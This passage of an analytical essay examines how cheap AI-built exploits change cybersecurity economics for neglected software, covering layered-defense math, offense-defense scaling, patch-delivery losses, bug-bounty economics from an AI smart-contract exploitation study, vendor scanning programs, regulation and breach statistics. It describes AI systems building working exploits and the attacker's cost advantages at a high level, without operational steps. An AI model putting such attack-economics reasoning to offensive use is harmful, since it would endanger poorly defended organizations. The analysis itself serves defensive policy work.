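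Cheaper attacks make such victims more common. Suppose a ransom is $20,000. If an attack costs $10,000 for each firm the gang locks, half of the firms must pay for the gang to break even. If the cost falls to $1,000, only one in twenty must pay, and the other nineteen suffer damage that earns the gang nothing. If 1% of the 1.25 million US firms that Florêncio and Herley counted each had to spend $50,000 on recovery, they would spend $625 million in total, even if none of them paid a ransom.

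## How layered defenses hold up against many more attempts

The difficulty of making money from a break-in doesn't stop spies or saboteurs. Layered defenses, the separate safeguards that one of Ptacek's colleagues expected to keep exploitation difficult, work against every kind of attacker. But cheap AI lets attackers try many more times, so defenders need to know how many more layers to add.

In *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2026), Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), analyzes how layered defenses would hold up against many more attempts. He posted a first version in April 2025, a year before any AI model took over AISI's simulated company network, and the paper contains no measurements of real attacks. Worms and networks of hijacked computers already make huge numbers of attempts, but the attempts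 are all alike, so a defense that stops one usually stops them all. Lohn considers what would happen if every attempt were different, as attempts by AI agents might be.

### Each layer multiplies the attempts an attacker needs

Suppose a system has n layers, each of which fails against any one attempt with probability p, and that the layers and the attempts are all independent of one another. An attempt then gets through every layer with probability pⁿ. All N attempts fail with probability (1 − pⁿ)^N, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

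1 − (1 − pⁿ)^N

If each layer stops 99% of the attempts that reach it, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of getting through a single layer, but only about a 0.01% chance of getting through three.

| Attempts | One layer | Two layers | Three layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01% | 0.0001% | 0.000001% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 10,000 | Almost certain | 63% | 1% | 0.01% |
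| 1,000,000 | Almost certain | Almost certain | 63% | 1% |

Each extra layer here offsets a hundredfold rise in attempts and multiplies the attacker's average cost of getting in by 100. If an attempt costs $85, as a long run on AISI's smaller practice network did, getting in costs $8,500 on average with one layer and $85 million with three. If the price per attempt fell to 85 cents, those averages would fall to $85 and $850,000. A firm that would bring an attacker $5,000 would then be worth attacking behind one layer but not behind three.

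Weaker defenses require more layers. In one of Lohn's examples, each defense fails 43% of the time, and ten of them keep the risk from five attackers down to 0.1%. By his formula, keeping the risk at that level takes 25 such defenses against a million attackers and 41 against a trillion. The number needed grows slowly, but Lohn notes that defenses also slow work down, annoy users and cost money, so using dozens of them may not be practical.

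Systems that attackers neglect are often in the one-layer column. Lohn mentions web services open to anyone on the internet, where an attack like the one on Heartbleed reaches the vulnerable program directly or perhaps through a filter. Many sites with small plugins fit that description. So do firms without two-factor authentication, where a stolen password may be all an intruder needs. More than half of British businesses are in that group. In the formula, such a system has no risk while it is neglected, because N is zero. Its risk rises to 63% once someone thinks it is worth 100 attempts, even if the system itself hasn't changed.

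### Attackers who learn and defenders who notice

Layers multiply an attacker's work only if a failed attempt teaches the attacker nothing. Lohn also considered attackers who learn, so that a layer they have beaten once stays beaten and they can concentrate on the next one. They then need an average of

n(1 − p)/p

attempts. For three layers with p = 0.01, that is 297 attempts instead of a million. At $85 each, the attack costs about $25,000 instead of $85 million, and an extra layer adds about $8,400 to the bill instead of multiplying it by 100.

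The defender's remaining advantage is that each attempt is a chance to notice the attacker. If an attempt goes unnoticed with probability u, and M attackers try independently, the chance that at least one gets through every layer unnoticed is

1 − (1 − u^(n(1 − p)/p))^M

Lohn's example has 100,000 attackers and 15 defenses. Each defense takes an average of 20 attempts to break, and the defender notices 5% of attempts. The chance of a breach is 4.4%. Doubling the number of attackers raises it only to about 9%. Doubling the number of defenses, the attempts each one takes or the detection rate cuts it to roughly one in 100 million. Halving the detection rate to 2.5% makes a breach almost certain.

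The 4.4% is also too low, because the formula treats every attacker as needing the average number of attempts. If each attempt has a 5% chance of beating a defense, some attackers will succeed on the first or second try, before anyone is likely to notice, and among 100,000 attackers a few will be that lucky at defense after defense. Accounting for this variation, the chance of getting past one defense unnoticed is p/(1 − u(1 − p)), which is 51%, compared with 38% if everyone needs the average. With 15 defenses, that difference raises the chance of a breach from 4.4% to about 99%. Lohn's general conclusion still holds, because increasing the number of defenses to 22 brings the chance back below 5%, but 15 can't be assumed to be safe.

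One attacker gets past a single defense of this strength unnoticed about half the time, even when somebody is watching. Many neglected systems have nobody watching, so an attacker who learns and keeps trying always gets in.

AI may improve detection. Maschmeyer (2026), in *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict*, expects AI to strengthen defense more than offense because it is good at detection and bad at deception. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* likewise forecasts opportunities for attackers in the short term and an advantage for defenders later. Lohn points out that defenders can also slow attackers down by locking accounts after failed logins, limiting how fast data can leave, or requiring a person to approve risky actions. Attackers who could move fast often go slowly anyway to avoid setting off alarms. All this helps organizations that monitor their systems and respond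 to alerts, which most of the long tail does not do.

Lohn sounded more pessimistic in December 2025. CSET's *Anthropic’s AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025) summarizes an op-ed in which he warned that layered defense might break down against adaptive attackers working at scale. His formulas are consistent with that warning if attackers learn quickly and defenders rarely notice them.

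### Layers that share a flaw

Three safeguards don't amount to three layers if they tend to fail together. Lohn dealt with this in the paper that introduced the model, *Defense in Depth* (Lohn, 2019), by adding a dependence factor f. The chance that one attempt gets through every layer becomes

f^(n−1) · pⁿ

If an attacker makes 100 attempts against the three layers with p = 0.01, the chance of a breach is 0.01% when f is 1, because the layers are then independent. The chance rises to 1% when f is 10. When f is 100, anyone who gets through the first layer also gets through the others, so the chance is 63%, the same as for one layer.

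A single flaw shared by all the layers is worse in one respect, because adding more layers with the same flaw doesn't help. Suppose one administrator password opens all three safeguards, or all three contain the same faulty component, as many products once contained a version of OpenSSL with the Heartbleed flaw. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exploiting the shared flaw, at least one of 100 attempts will succeed about 9.5% of the time, and at least one of 10,000 almost always will, whether there are three layers or thirty. A new layer can also give attackers another way in, because safeguards are software with flaws of their own, and security products are a frequent target of zero-day attacks.

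Attackers can also go around the layers. Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026) describes the chance of a breach as an "OR-of-ANDs", meaning that an attacker can choose any path but has to beat every defense on it. If a company has 99 entrances behind three layers and one forgotten server behind a single layer, an attacker who makes 100 attempts on that server has a 63% chance of getting in. The application that Equifax failed to patch was a forgotten entrance like this.

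The assumption that attempts are independent favors the attacker, and it may not hold either. If 100 attempts are really five different ideas tried 20 times each, the chance of getting through one layer is about 5%, not 63%. In 2019 Lohn thought that hackers' close-knit communities would make their attacks alike, and he calculated that similarity among attackers helps defenders more than similarity among defenses hurts them. Criminals who use the same few AI models could also repeat one another. But runs of the same model can differ, as the mixed results of repeated searches in *HoF-Bench* showed. The number of effectively independent attempts is therefore probably smaller than the number an attacker pays for, but larger than the number of models.

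### What happens after the alarm

In Lohn's model, a defender who discovers an attacker learns from the records which defenses failed and repairs them all by resetting passwords, changing permissions and installing patches. An attacker who returns then has to start over. A firm that keeps no records can't tell which defenses failed, and no firm can patch a device whose maker has stopped supporting it. If the defender removes an intruder but doesn't repair the defenses, the intruder resumes from the same place, so detecting the attack gains the defender little.

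Lohn left out two other effects, one that helps defenders and one that helps attackers. Repairing a flaw after one attack also shuts out every other attacker who had found it, so real defenders may do better than his formula predicts. Attackers would do better if they shared what they learned, but Lohn assumes they keep it to themselves because defenders might be listening.

His 2019 paper shows why repair alone can't make up for having few layers. If broken defenses stay broken until the defender finds and fixes them, the number of defenses has to exceed

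M × (time to find and fix a broken defense)/(time to break one)

Suppose a defender takes ten days to find and fix a broken defense, and each attacker breaks one a day. The defender needs more than ten defenses against one attacker and more than 100 against ten. Lohn calls this "playing whack-a-mole" and considers it hopeless for organizations that face many attackers, unless they can repair defenses very quickly or slow the attackers down a lot.

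Faster repair still helps. Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, simulated a network of 260 connected systems in which AI finds flaws eight times as fast as before. Damage, with compromised systems weighted by importance, was 0.66 when repair capacity doubled, 0.83 when connections between systems were weakened by 60%, and 0.62 with both changes. Repair reduced damage more in this simulation, but Faghani prioritizes separating systems in his abstract for networks built around a few hubs. He chose the parameters himself, so the ranking of these defenses is more informative than the exact values.

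### When both sides search harder

Layers limit what an attacker can do with a flaw. Defenders can also remove the flaws, and AI makes searching cheaper for them as well as for attackers. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked who gains when both sides put more effort into the search. In their model a system has V flaws, and the attacker acquires a zero-day by finding one that the defender has missed. If the attacker finds A flaws and the defender finds D, each at random, the expected number of zero-days is

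A × (V − D)/V

Neither A nor D can exceed V. The table shows a system with ten flaws.

| Flaws the attacker finds | Zero-days if the defender finds as many | Zero-days if the defender never searches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 3 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 8 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |

When attacker and defender each search a little, they mostly find different flaws, so extra effort on both sides gives the attacker more zero-days. This continues until each has found half the flaws. After that, the attacker has fewer zero-days as the defender finds more of the remaining flaws, and none once the defender has found them all. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. They compare it to a wall along a border. Invaders can go around half a wall, so building the second half helps the defender far more than building the first.

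The attacker's workload follows the same pattern. To get one zero-day on average, an attacker has to find two flaws if the defender has found five of the ten, but all ten if the defender has found nine.

In the right-hand column, the attacker's gains never decline. The benefit that arrives later in the model comes entirely from the defender's search for flaws, so cheaper AI doesn't bring it to software whose owner never searches. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) reaches a similar result by treating open flaws as a queue. Speeding up both sides fourfold leaves the typical number of open flaws unchanged, but speeding up only the attack, which is the realistic case for a trailing-edge organization, raises it sharply.

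A little searching by defenders doesn't change much either. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that attackers are unlikely to find the same flaws as defenders, so finding and fixing flaws barely hinders attackers. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model supports this at low levels of effort, where a defender who finds one flaw in ten reduces the number of usable flaws an attacker can expect to find by only a tenth.

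If the two sides tend to find the same flaws, the defender does better. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought that highly optimized tools might find the same flaws more often than human researchers do. In the extreme case, where both sides use the same model and find the same flaws in the same order, a defender who searches as much as the attacker and patches in time leaves no zero-days, however much both search. In the smart-contract study, GPT-5 and a real attacker found the same flaw, but this didn't protect anyone because nobody had patched the contract.

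### Whether flaws run out

The model assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search. Firefox is a good test of whether a defender can find every flaw, because its developers have searched hard. After Mozilla fixed the 271 flaws it announced in *The zero-days are numbered*, Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, called the defects "finite" and said defenders could "finally find them all", according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*.

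New flaws were still turning up six months later. Firefox 159, released on October 27, 2026, fixed 167 flaws, 108 of them high-severity, according to Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026). In November, OpenAI announced that its GPT-6 Cyber model had found 81 previously unknown flaws in the browser, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). These counts can't show whether the supply of undiscovered flaws is shrinking. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, explain that Mozilla used to group memory flaws found by its own staff under one identifier and now publishes each separately, which raises the total even if nothing else changes.

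New code also brings new flaws, which in Faghani's model replenish the supply as searchers deplete it. If developers add ten flaws a month and searchers find a tenth of the remaining flaws each month, the number remaining settles at 100. If searchers find half of them each month, it settles at 20. Searching harder therefore keeps lowering the number but never brings it to zero. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) adds that the expected number of exploits stays finite only if attackers' activity around a flaw grows more slowly than defenders discover and patch flaws.

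According to a proof in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, complete protection against a fixed number of weaknesses requires that each remaining weakness have some chance of discovery in every round of testing, that repairs work, and that later updates not undo them. The proof concerns attacks on AI systems, but the reasoning applies to ordinary flaws. With 1,000 flaws and a 1% chance of finding each one per round, a defender can be 95% sure of having fixed them all after about 990 rounds. If nobody is testing, the chance is zero and the flaws remain.

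Abandoned software fits the assumption of a fixed number of flaws better than Firefox does, because nobody is adding code to it. Much of it is also small and easy to search, so a search could reach the point where it benefits defenders far sooner than in a browser. But someone has to run the search and deliver the fix. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agreed with Mozilla that AI favors defenders, provided they can patch and get the patches to users quickly.

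## Whether defenders can protect neglected software

Schneier's condition, that defenders get their patches to users quickly, is the hardest one for neglected software to meet. An attacker who finds a flaw needs a working exploit and a way to reach some of the machines that have it, while a defender has to write a fix that breaks nothing else, release it, and get it onto every machine. AI has reduced the effort of finding flaws for both sides, but finding them is usually a smaller part of the defender's work than of the attacker's.

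In a hypothetical example, 500 clinics use the same booking program. An attacker spends $10,000 finding a flaw and $10,000 building an exploit. The program's maker also spends $10,000 finding the flaw, then $5,000 writing and testing a fix and $50 per clinic installing it, for a total of $40,000. If AI cuts the cost of finding flaws and building exploits by 99% and other costs stay the same, the attacker's total falls from $20,000 to $200 and the maker's from $40,000 to $30,100.

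PentesterLab (2026), a company that trains security testers, argues that AI helps defenders more than attackers. Teams that sell exploits work in secrecy and can't send their targets' code through a commercial AI service, so they depend on weaker models they run themselves. Defenders can use the best models on their own code. Many modern exploits also combine several flaws, so fixing one breaks the attack, and defenders can rewrite fragile code without first proving that anyone could exploit it. The argument works well for a company with source code, programmers and regular releases. But these advantages don't help a clinic whose software vendor has gone out of business, and a single flaw is often enough to break into neglected software.

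Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, gives one reason why even well-equipped defenders don't catch up completely by attacking their own systems. Attackers can adapt to a new defense at once, while defenders have to fix each flaw they find without interrupting service or breaking compatibility.

### One fix, from discovery to the last device

In early 2026 Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an open-source encryption library that billions of devices use. According to Anthropic, the flaw would have let an attacker run a fake bank website that looked genuine to visitors. The library's developers have fixed it. Most flaws that AI finds don't get that far. The public dashboard of Anthropic (2026) counts how many of its models' findings in open-source software had reached each stage by November 2:

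| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without a check | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed by the project | 629 |

The first delay is human checking. About 28,000 candidate flaws had reached neither a reviewer nor a maintainer, and Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of the 6,009 flaws that the firms confirmed. It attributes the gap between confirmed and reported flaws to limited capacity.

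Reports then wait on maintainers, who had not acknowledged 29% of them. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic in May to send reports more slowly because they needed time to design fixes. At the time, a high-severity or critical flaw took two weeks to fix on average, so one person fixing them one after another would finish about 26 a year. If a project has no maintainer, there is no one to act on the report.

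A fix may still not reach the version that people use. Bressers (2026), in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, discusses what Nisimi calls backport gaps, where a project fixes its main development code but not a released version. Bressers writes that these gaps used to be very hard to find and are now very easy to find. This also helps attackers, who can work from the published fix.

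Makers of products that contain the library then have to update those products, as after Heartbleed, but some makers no longer exist and others never gave their devices a way to receive updates. Even when an update exists, somebody has to install it. If a contractor set up a camera for a shop that has since changed hands, the new owner may not know that it needs updating, or even that it is connected to the internet.

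The losses at each step multiply. If manufacturers still support half of all devices, release an update for 80% of those, and owners install it on 60% of the devices that have one available, only 24% of all devices are patched. Free, instant discovery of vulnerabilities would not raise that share. AI could help with the later steps by writing and testing fixes, but it can't install an update on a device that has no way of receiving one.

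### When searching pays only for the attacker

Neglected software also depends on strangers to find its flaws, and those who want to steal have more to gain than those who would report them. Tests of A1, an AI system that finds and exploits flaws in smart contracts, put this difference in dollars. In mid-2025, its developers ran it with six commercial and open models on simulated copies of 36 past thefts. The strongest model, OpenAI's o3-pro, built a profitable exploit in 54% of its runs, and the 432 runs across all models cost about $335.

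The developers then asked what would happen if attackers and honest researchers both used such a tool. In their model, each scan costs c, a share ρ of contracts has an exploitable flaw, and each side has an even chance of finding it first. An attacker who wins the race takes the contract's full value, V. An honest researcher gets a bounty, a reward for reporting the flaw, worth a fraction b of that value. The expected profits per scan are

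attacker: ρV/2 − c

researcher: ρbV/2 − c

so the attacker breaks even at V = 2c/ρ and the researcher at V = 2c/(bρ). With $3 a scan and a bounty of 10%, the results are:

| Contracts with an exploitable flaw | Attacker breaks even at | Researcher breaks even at |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $6,000 | $60,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $60,000 | $600,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $600,000 | $6 million |

Attackers and defenders use the same tool at the same price and with the same chance of success, so the tenfold gap between them comes entirely from the size of the reward. The gap grows over time because both can reinvest what they earn. An attacker who steals $100,000 can buy about 33,000 more scans, while a defender who earns a $10,000 bounty can buy about 3,300.

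Cheaper scanning doesn't close the gap between attackers and researchers. At 30 cents a scan, and with one contract in 1,000 flawed, an attacker breaks even on contracts worth $600 and a researcher on contracts worth $6,000. Nobody would have paid to search contracts worth between $600 and $6,000 at the old price, and now only thieves can profit from searching them. A1's developers conclude that closing the gap would require raising bounties close to the full value of the exploit or making scanning ten times cheaper for defenders, presumably without making it cheaper for attackers too.

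The model assumes a fixed bounty rate and leaves out the cost of human checking. Its defender is a bounty hunter rather than the contract's owner, who could lose everything the contract holds. If one contract in 1,000 has a flaw and a thief would otherwise be certain to find it, a $3 scan is worthwhile for an owner with more than $3,000 in a contract. So the gap disappears when owners search their own code in time. For most neglected software nobody offers a bounty, so the bounty rate is zero and no researcher can break even.

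Defenders also need to start early. A1's developers could date the period of vulnerability for 19 of the thefts. In simulations based on those dates, o3-pro had a 46.5% chance of building an exploit before the real theft if it started as soon as the flaw existed, and a 21% chance if it started a week later.

### Spending that moves the attack elsewhere

An owner who searches for vulnerabilities and patches them may send the attacker to someone else. Bono argues that an attacker who can choose among many defenders picks the one with the highest expected value, the chance of a break-in multiplied by the gain.

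Suppose that an attack is worth $10,000 on average against a hospital, $8,000 against a law firm and $6,000 against a small clinic. The hospital halves its chance of a break-in, which lowers its value to $5,000, so the attacker turns to the law firm. The law firm does the same, and the attacker turns to the clinic, which can't afford to respond. The spending cut the attacker's expected gain from $10,000 to $6,000, but much of its effect was to move the attack to a different victim. Bono calls this a zero-sum contest, and defenders overspend on it as they do in the weakest-target game.

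Only organizations with money to spend can overspend this way. Trailing-edge organizations spend too little, and attacks shift to them. Cheap AI weakens this shift, because an attacker who can attack all three targets doesn't have to choose among them. The hospital's precautions then no longer endanger the clinic, which would have been attacked anyway.

Bono thinks defenders spend too little on shared detection, in which a warning sign in one place helps people recognize an attack in another. His formal model covers a single defender with N possible points of attack. If the staff can process only a fixed number of signals, the attacker's relative advantage grows in proportion to

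N/(1 + γ(N − 1))

where γ, between 0 and 1, measures how much a signal at one point helps detection at the others. With 100 points of attack and no sharing of signals, this factor is 100. With γ at only 0.1 it falls to about 9, and with full sharing it is 1, the same as for a single point. Small amounts of sharing therefore do most of the work.

Detecting a campaign against many organizations takes signals from all of them, which no single defender has. Each contributor pays its own costs, but others get most of the benefit. A service that costs $200,000 a year and saves each of 1,000 firms $500 is worth having, but no firm would pay for it alone, and each would rather let the others pay. Shared detection also protects the clinic, whereas private spending by its neighbors may harm it.

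Bono says he derives this last part from standard reasoning about public goods, not from a model with many defenders. He also notes a limit that particularly affects old software. If attackers corrupt a supplier's product, shared signals can't stop the corruption from spreading to customers and can only help catch what the attackers do afterwards.

### Who gets the free searches

Since early 2026, AI companies have been paying for some security work that nobody else would pay for. Project Glasswing had about 50 partners in May, and most had each found hundreds of serious flaws in their own software within a month. Cloudflare, which carries and protects internet traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high-severity or critical. Companies that own their code also fix it quickly. Anthropic's business customers patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a less capable public model. Open-source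 maintainers, many of them volunteers, had by then patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

Outsiders can measure only the open-source part of Glasswing. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that Anthropic's public records omit flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. In June, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it instead of releasing details.

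VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is more critical. It counts 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings, and only 15 more fixes than in September, although Anthropic had added almost 12,000 candidates. The dashboard shows 629 fixes for the same day. Anthropic reveals the ledger's entries in stages, which may explain part of the difference. Cornelißen thinks some of VulnCheck's criticism rests on a misreading of Anthropic's numbers. By either count, far fewer flaws have been fixed than found.

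Some of the 680 open-source projects that have received reports are not famous. The published entries include a health-data system and a library for industrial equipment. But 680 is tiny compared with the more than four million npm projects that have a single maintainer.

Anthropic's newer program is less likely to reach neglected projects. In October, *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) offered free, regular scans by Anthropic's strongest models to projects that sign up. The eligibility rules in *OSS Scanner* favor established projects with many users and a critical role in infrastructure or security, and usually exclude new ones. The service is meant for maintainers who already keep up with reports of serious flaws. A neglected project has few users and nobody reading its reports, so it would fall short on both criteria.

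The scanner's reports also go out without human review, so maintainers have to check them. According to VulnCheck, curl's developers had rejected 19 of the 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity, and had nine left to assess. If a team as experienced as curl's has to reject most of the reports it has assessed, a part-time maintainer may stop reading them.

OpenAI's equivalent, Patch the Planet, puts more effort into the fixes by having security engineers work with maintainers on each patch. OpenAI founded it with the security company Trail of Bits, and it began with more than 30 widely used projects, including the programming languages Python and Go. OpenAI later reported 858 issues, 263 patches and 143 patches accepted by maintainers across 41 projects. That is one accepted patch for every six issues, compared with one for every eight of Anthropic's reports,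 although the two companies may count issues differently.

GitHub, the largest host of open-source code, and its owner Microsoft went further in limiting what maintainers have to read. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot that reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects. An average of about 16 reports per project is manageable, but the pilot has covered very few projects so far.

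Money for maintainers follows a similar pattern. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund for open-source security, and OpenAI has committed $17 million in credits and support. The combined $52 million would come to about $8,000 for each of the roughly 6,500 npm components that have over a million downloads a month and only one maintainer, which is enough to pay for some real work. It would come to $13 each if divided among all four million single-maintainer projects.

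Proofs could protect some libraries for longer. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after patching bugs it had found. Such a proof rules out a whole class of mistakes instead of removing them one at a time. Writing one used to take years of expert work, and the proof for the seL4 operating system kernel took 20 person-years.

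Each proof covers only specific properties. For one library, the proof shows that single-threaded test programs built from it can't crash with a memory error on inputs up to a set size. It doesn't cover larger inputs or other kinds of mistake. Proofs suit neglected code in one respect, because a proof stays valid as long as nobody changes the code. But if a proof attempt uncovers a bug, somebody still has to release a fix and get people to install it.

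All these programs start from code that somebody publishes or owns and can change, so they don't cover devices whose makers have gone out of business, or software that a company wrote for itself years ago and no longer has staff to maintain.

### What updates, law and insurance can change

Automatic updates help the most where owners pay no attention, because owners don't have to install each update themselves. They already protect browsers and phones. WordPress has offered automatic updates for plugins since 2020, but site owners have to turn them on, and an update arrives only if the plugin's developer writes one. Attackers can also exploit updates. In 2020, spies hid malicious code in an update from the software company SolarWinds.

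The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, turns some of these practices into legal duties. Since September 2026, makers of products with digital components have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting. From December 2027, they must also supply security fixes for as long as they expect people to use a product, normally at least five years, and install them automatically by default where practical. Serious violations can bring fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover.

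The law will do little for software that people neglect today. Makers don't have to provide fixes for products that reach the market before December 2027 unless somebody substantially modifies the product, and volunteers who give software away are mostly exempt. A maker that goes bankrupt can't provide fixes even if the law requires them.

Old devices that no longer get fixes have to be disconnected or replaced. In February 2026 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, ordered federal civilian agencies to replace routers, firewalls and similar equipment that no longer receives updates. Since 2024 Britain has required makers of consumer devices to state how long they will supply updates. Neither rule requires households or small firms to replace a router that still works. The owner pays for the replacement, while most of the benefit goes to the people attackers would have targeted through the old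 router.

Liability can shift such costs to the people who could prevent the harm. In the earlier example, a firm's customers bear £30,000 of the £50,000 loss from a breach. If the firm had to compensate them, security would be worth buying once the yearly risk of a breach reached 10%, instead of 25%.

A new EU directive on product liability moves partly in this direction. It covers products sold after December 9, 2026, treats software as a product, and lets people claim compensation if a missing security update leads to injury, damaged property or the loss of private data. Only individuals can claim, so the directive doesn't help a small firm that loses money through a supplier's unpatched program.

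Insurance remains voluntary for most firms, and its effect on security depends on the risk. At a 1% risk, fair insurance for the firm in the liability example costs a tenth as much as good security, so the firm is better off insuring and staying vulnerable. At a 20% risk, the insurance costs twice as much as good security, so an insurer has a strong reason to demand better security or offer a discount for it.

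Insurers also see attacks on thousands of customers, so they are well placed to run the shared detection that Bono wants. But one AI-built exploit could hit many of those customers at once. An insurer covering 1,000 such firms, each with a 1% annual risk of a £50,000 loss, expects to pay £500,000 a year. If attackers used one flaw in a common program to breach 200 of them, the insurer would owe £10 million and might stop covering old software.

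### The long run and the years before it

Schneier expects defenders to gain the advantage eventually, at least for new software. *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, on Schneier on Security, describes a future in which AI tools find and repair flaws before developers release a program. Once someone fixes a flaw, attackers can no longer use it, and the fix lasts. Defenders who share information can also divide the work of searching, much as attackers spread the effort of developing an exploit over many victims.

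Schneier is less confident about old software. Much of it has no security team, and some of it can't be patched. He also doubts that AI will repair flaws as easily as it finds them, because a good repair takes broader testing and an understanding of the whole system. If defenders can't reliably patch old software, he expects attackers to concentrate on it.

If a product's maker no longer fixes its software, customers could repair it themselves. In *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security), Bruce Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron describe a "self-healing network" in which an organization's AI agents find flaws in the products it uses and write their own patches. This would help most with abandoned products, since nobody else will fix them. But customers would need the legal right to change the software, and it is unclear who would pay if a homemade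 patch stopped a hospital's equipment from working. The essay presents its forecasts as speculation.

In July, Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* predicted an "enormous" long-run benefit from AI that finds and fixes flaws, but also a period of greater volatility. The danger to neglected systems depends on how long that period lasts. If people replace 10% of the remaining old devices each year, 59% of today's devices will still be in use after five years and 35% after ten. But open-weight models have recently been only four to seven months behind the best closed ones. Even if every device sold from tomorrow were secure, attackers would have cheap tools and a large supply of old targets for most of a decade.

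For machines that nobody will patch, Schneier suggests using AI systems to inspect incoming traffic and block attacks before they reach the vulnerable program. An internet provider or hosting company could do this for all its customers at once, even if the software's maker is gone and the machines' owners are inattentive. It would also add a second layer of defense to systems that have only one. But the provider would have to pay for it, and the provider gains little from protecting a customer's old router unless hijacked routers start to overload its own network.

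## What recorded attacks show so far

The volatile period that Schneier predicts should show up in records of real attacks. If AI is removing the attention constraint, attackers should be exploiting more distinct products, including ones with few users. Their victims should be getting smaller, because poorer firms become worth attacking when each attack takes less work. Attackers should be using known flaws sooner, since a model can turn a published fix into an exploit within a day. Attacks within one campaign should vary more, because an agent can adapt each attempt to what it finds.

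All of this could happen without AI. When researchers publish more flaws, attackers have more to choose from. When security companies add sensors or partners, they see attacks they used to miss. Ransomware gangs look for new victims when the old ones stop paying. Dates help separate these causes from AI, because AI models rarely built working exploits before 2026, and in April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organizations. Figures that end in 2025 are therefore mostly a baseline, and the first half of 2026 is the earliest period in which many AI-built exploits could appear.

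### More products under attack

Nobody publishes the most useful figure, the number of attacked products grouped by how many users they have. The catalogs count flaws instead, and their totals differ. For the first half of 2026, Garrity listed 495 newly exploited flaws, Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) listed 239, and CISA's official catalog listed 82. The number of published flaws grew 45% by Garrity's count and 8% by Flashpoint's. Garrity's 10% rise in exploited flaws is small compared with these differences.

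Flashpoint also found public exploit code for 19% of the 21,667 published flaws it collected, or about 4,100. Even if all 239 attacked flaws were among them, attackers did not exploit about 94% of the flaws that had public exploit code.

The clearest shift to new targets is toward AI products. Garrity counted 28 exploited flaws in tools for building models, running agents and automating office work, many of them open-source projects. In one of these products, attackers stole login details, installed programs that mine cryptocurrency and tried to move deeper into the network. These tools resemble the long tail because they are new and few experts have studied them. But Garrity points out that companies connect them to sensitive data, which would make them attractive to attackers even if exploits were still expensive.

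Google's count of zero-days shows no surge. Charrier and colleagues recorded 90 in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. Attackers did spread out somewhat, since 20 vendors had exactly one zero-day used against them and a record 48% of the total were in business products. Groups seeking money used nine zero-days, up from five in 2024 but below the ten in 2023. Their use is important to track because criminals are the attackers most likely to have gone without zero-days due to cost, but the 2025 figure predates the AI models that could change it.

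Breach investigations seem to give the prediction more support. Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), a yearly study of data breaches, covers more than 22,000 of them. Attackers first got in by exploiting a flaw in 31% of cases, up from 20% a year earlier, making this more common than using stolen passwords for the first time. But Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that the breaches happened between November 2024 and October 2025, before the surge in AI-assisted searches for flaws.

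Slower patching is a more likely cause. The typical organization in Verizon's data had 16 flaws from CISA's catalog to fix, up from 11 the year before, and took a median of 43 days to fix one everywhere, up from 32. Verizon also collected more data in bulk from large extortion campaigns, where one flaw can account for many victims. Sophos' survey *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) shows the opposite trend for ransomware, where exploited flaws fell from 32% to 18% of root causes.

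In Verizon's data, exploited flaws started 26% of breaches at firms with fewer than 1,000 employees, a slightly smaller share than elsewhere. If easily made exploits were letting attackers into small organizations first, that share should be larger than elsewhere.

### Smaller victims

Verizon found that about 96% of the ransomware victims whose size it knew had fewer than 1,000 employees. Far more than 96% of all firms are that small, so large firms are overrepresented among these victims. The category also includes both dentists' offices and manufacturers with 900 employees.

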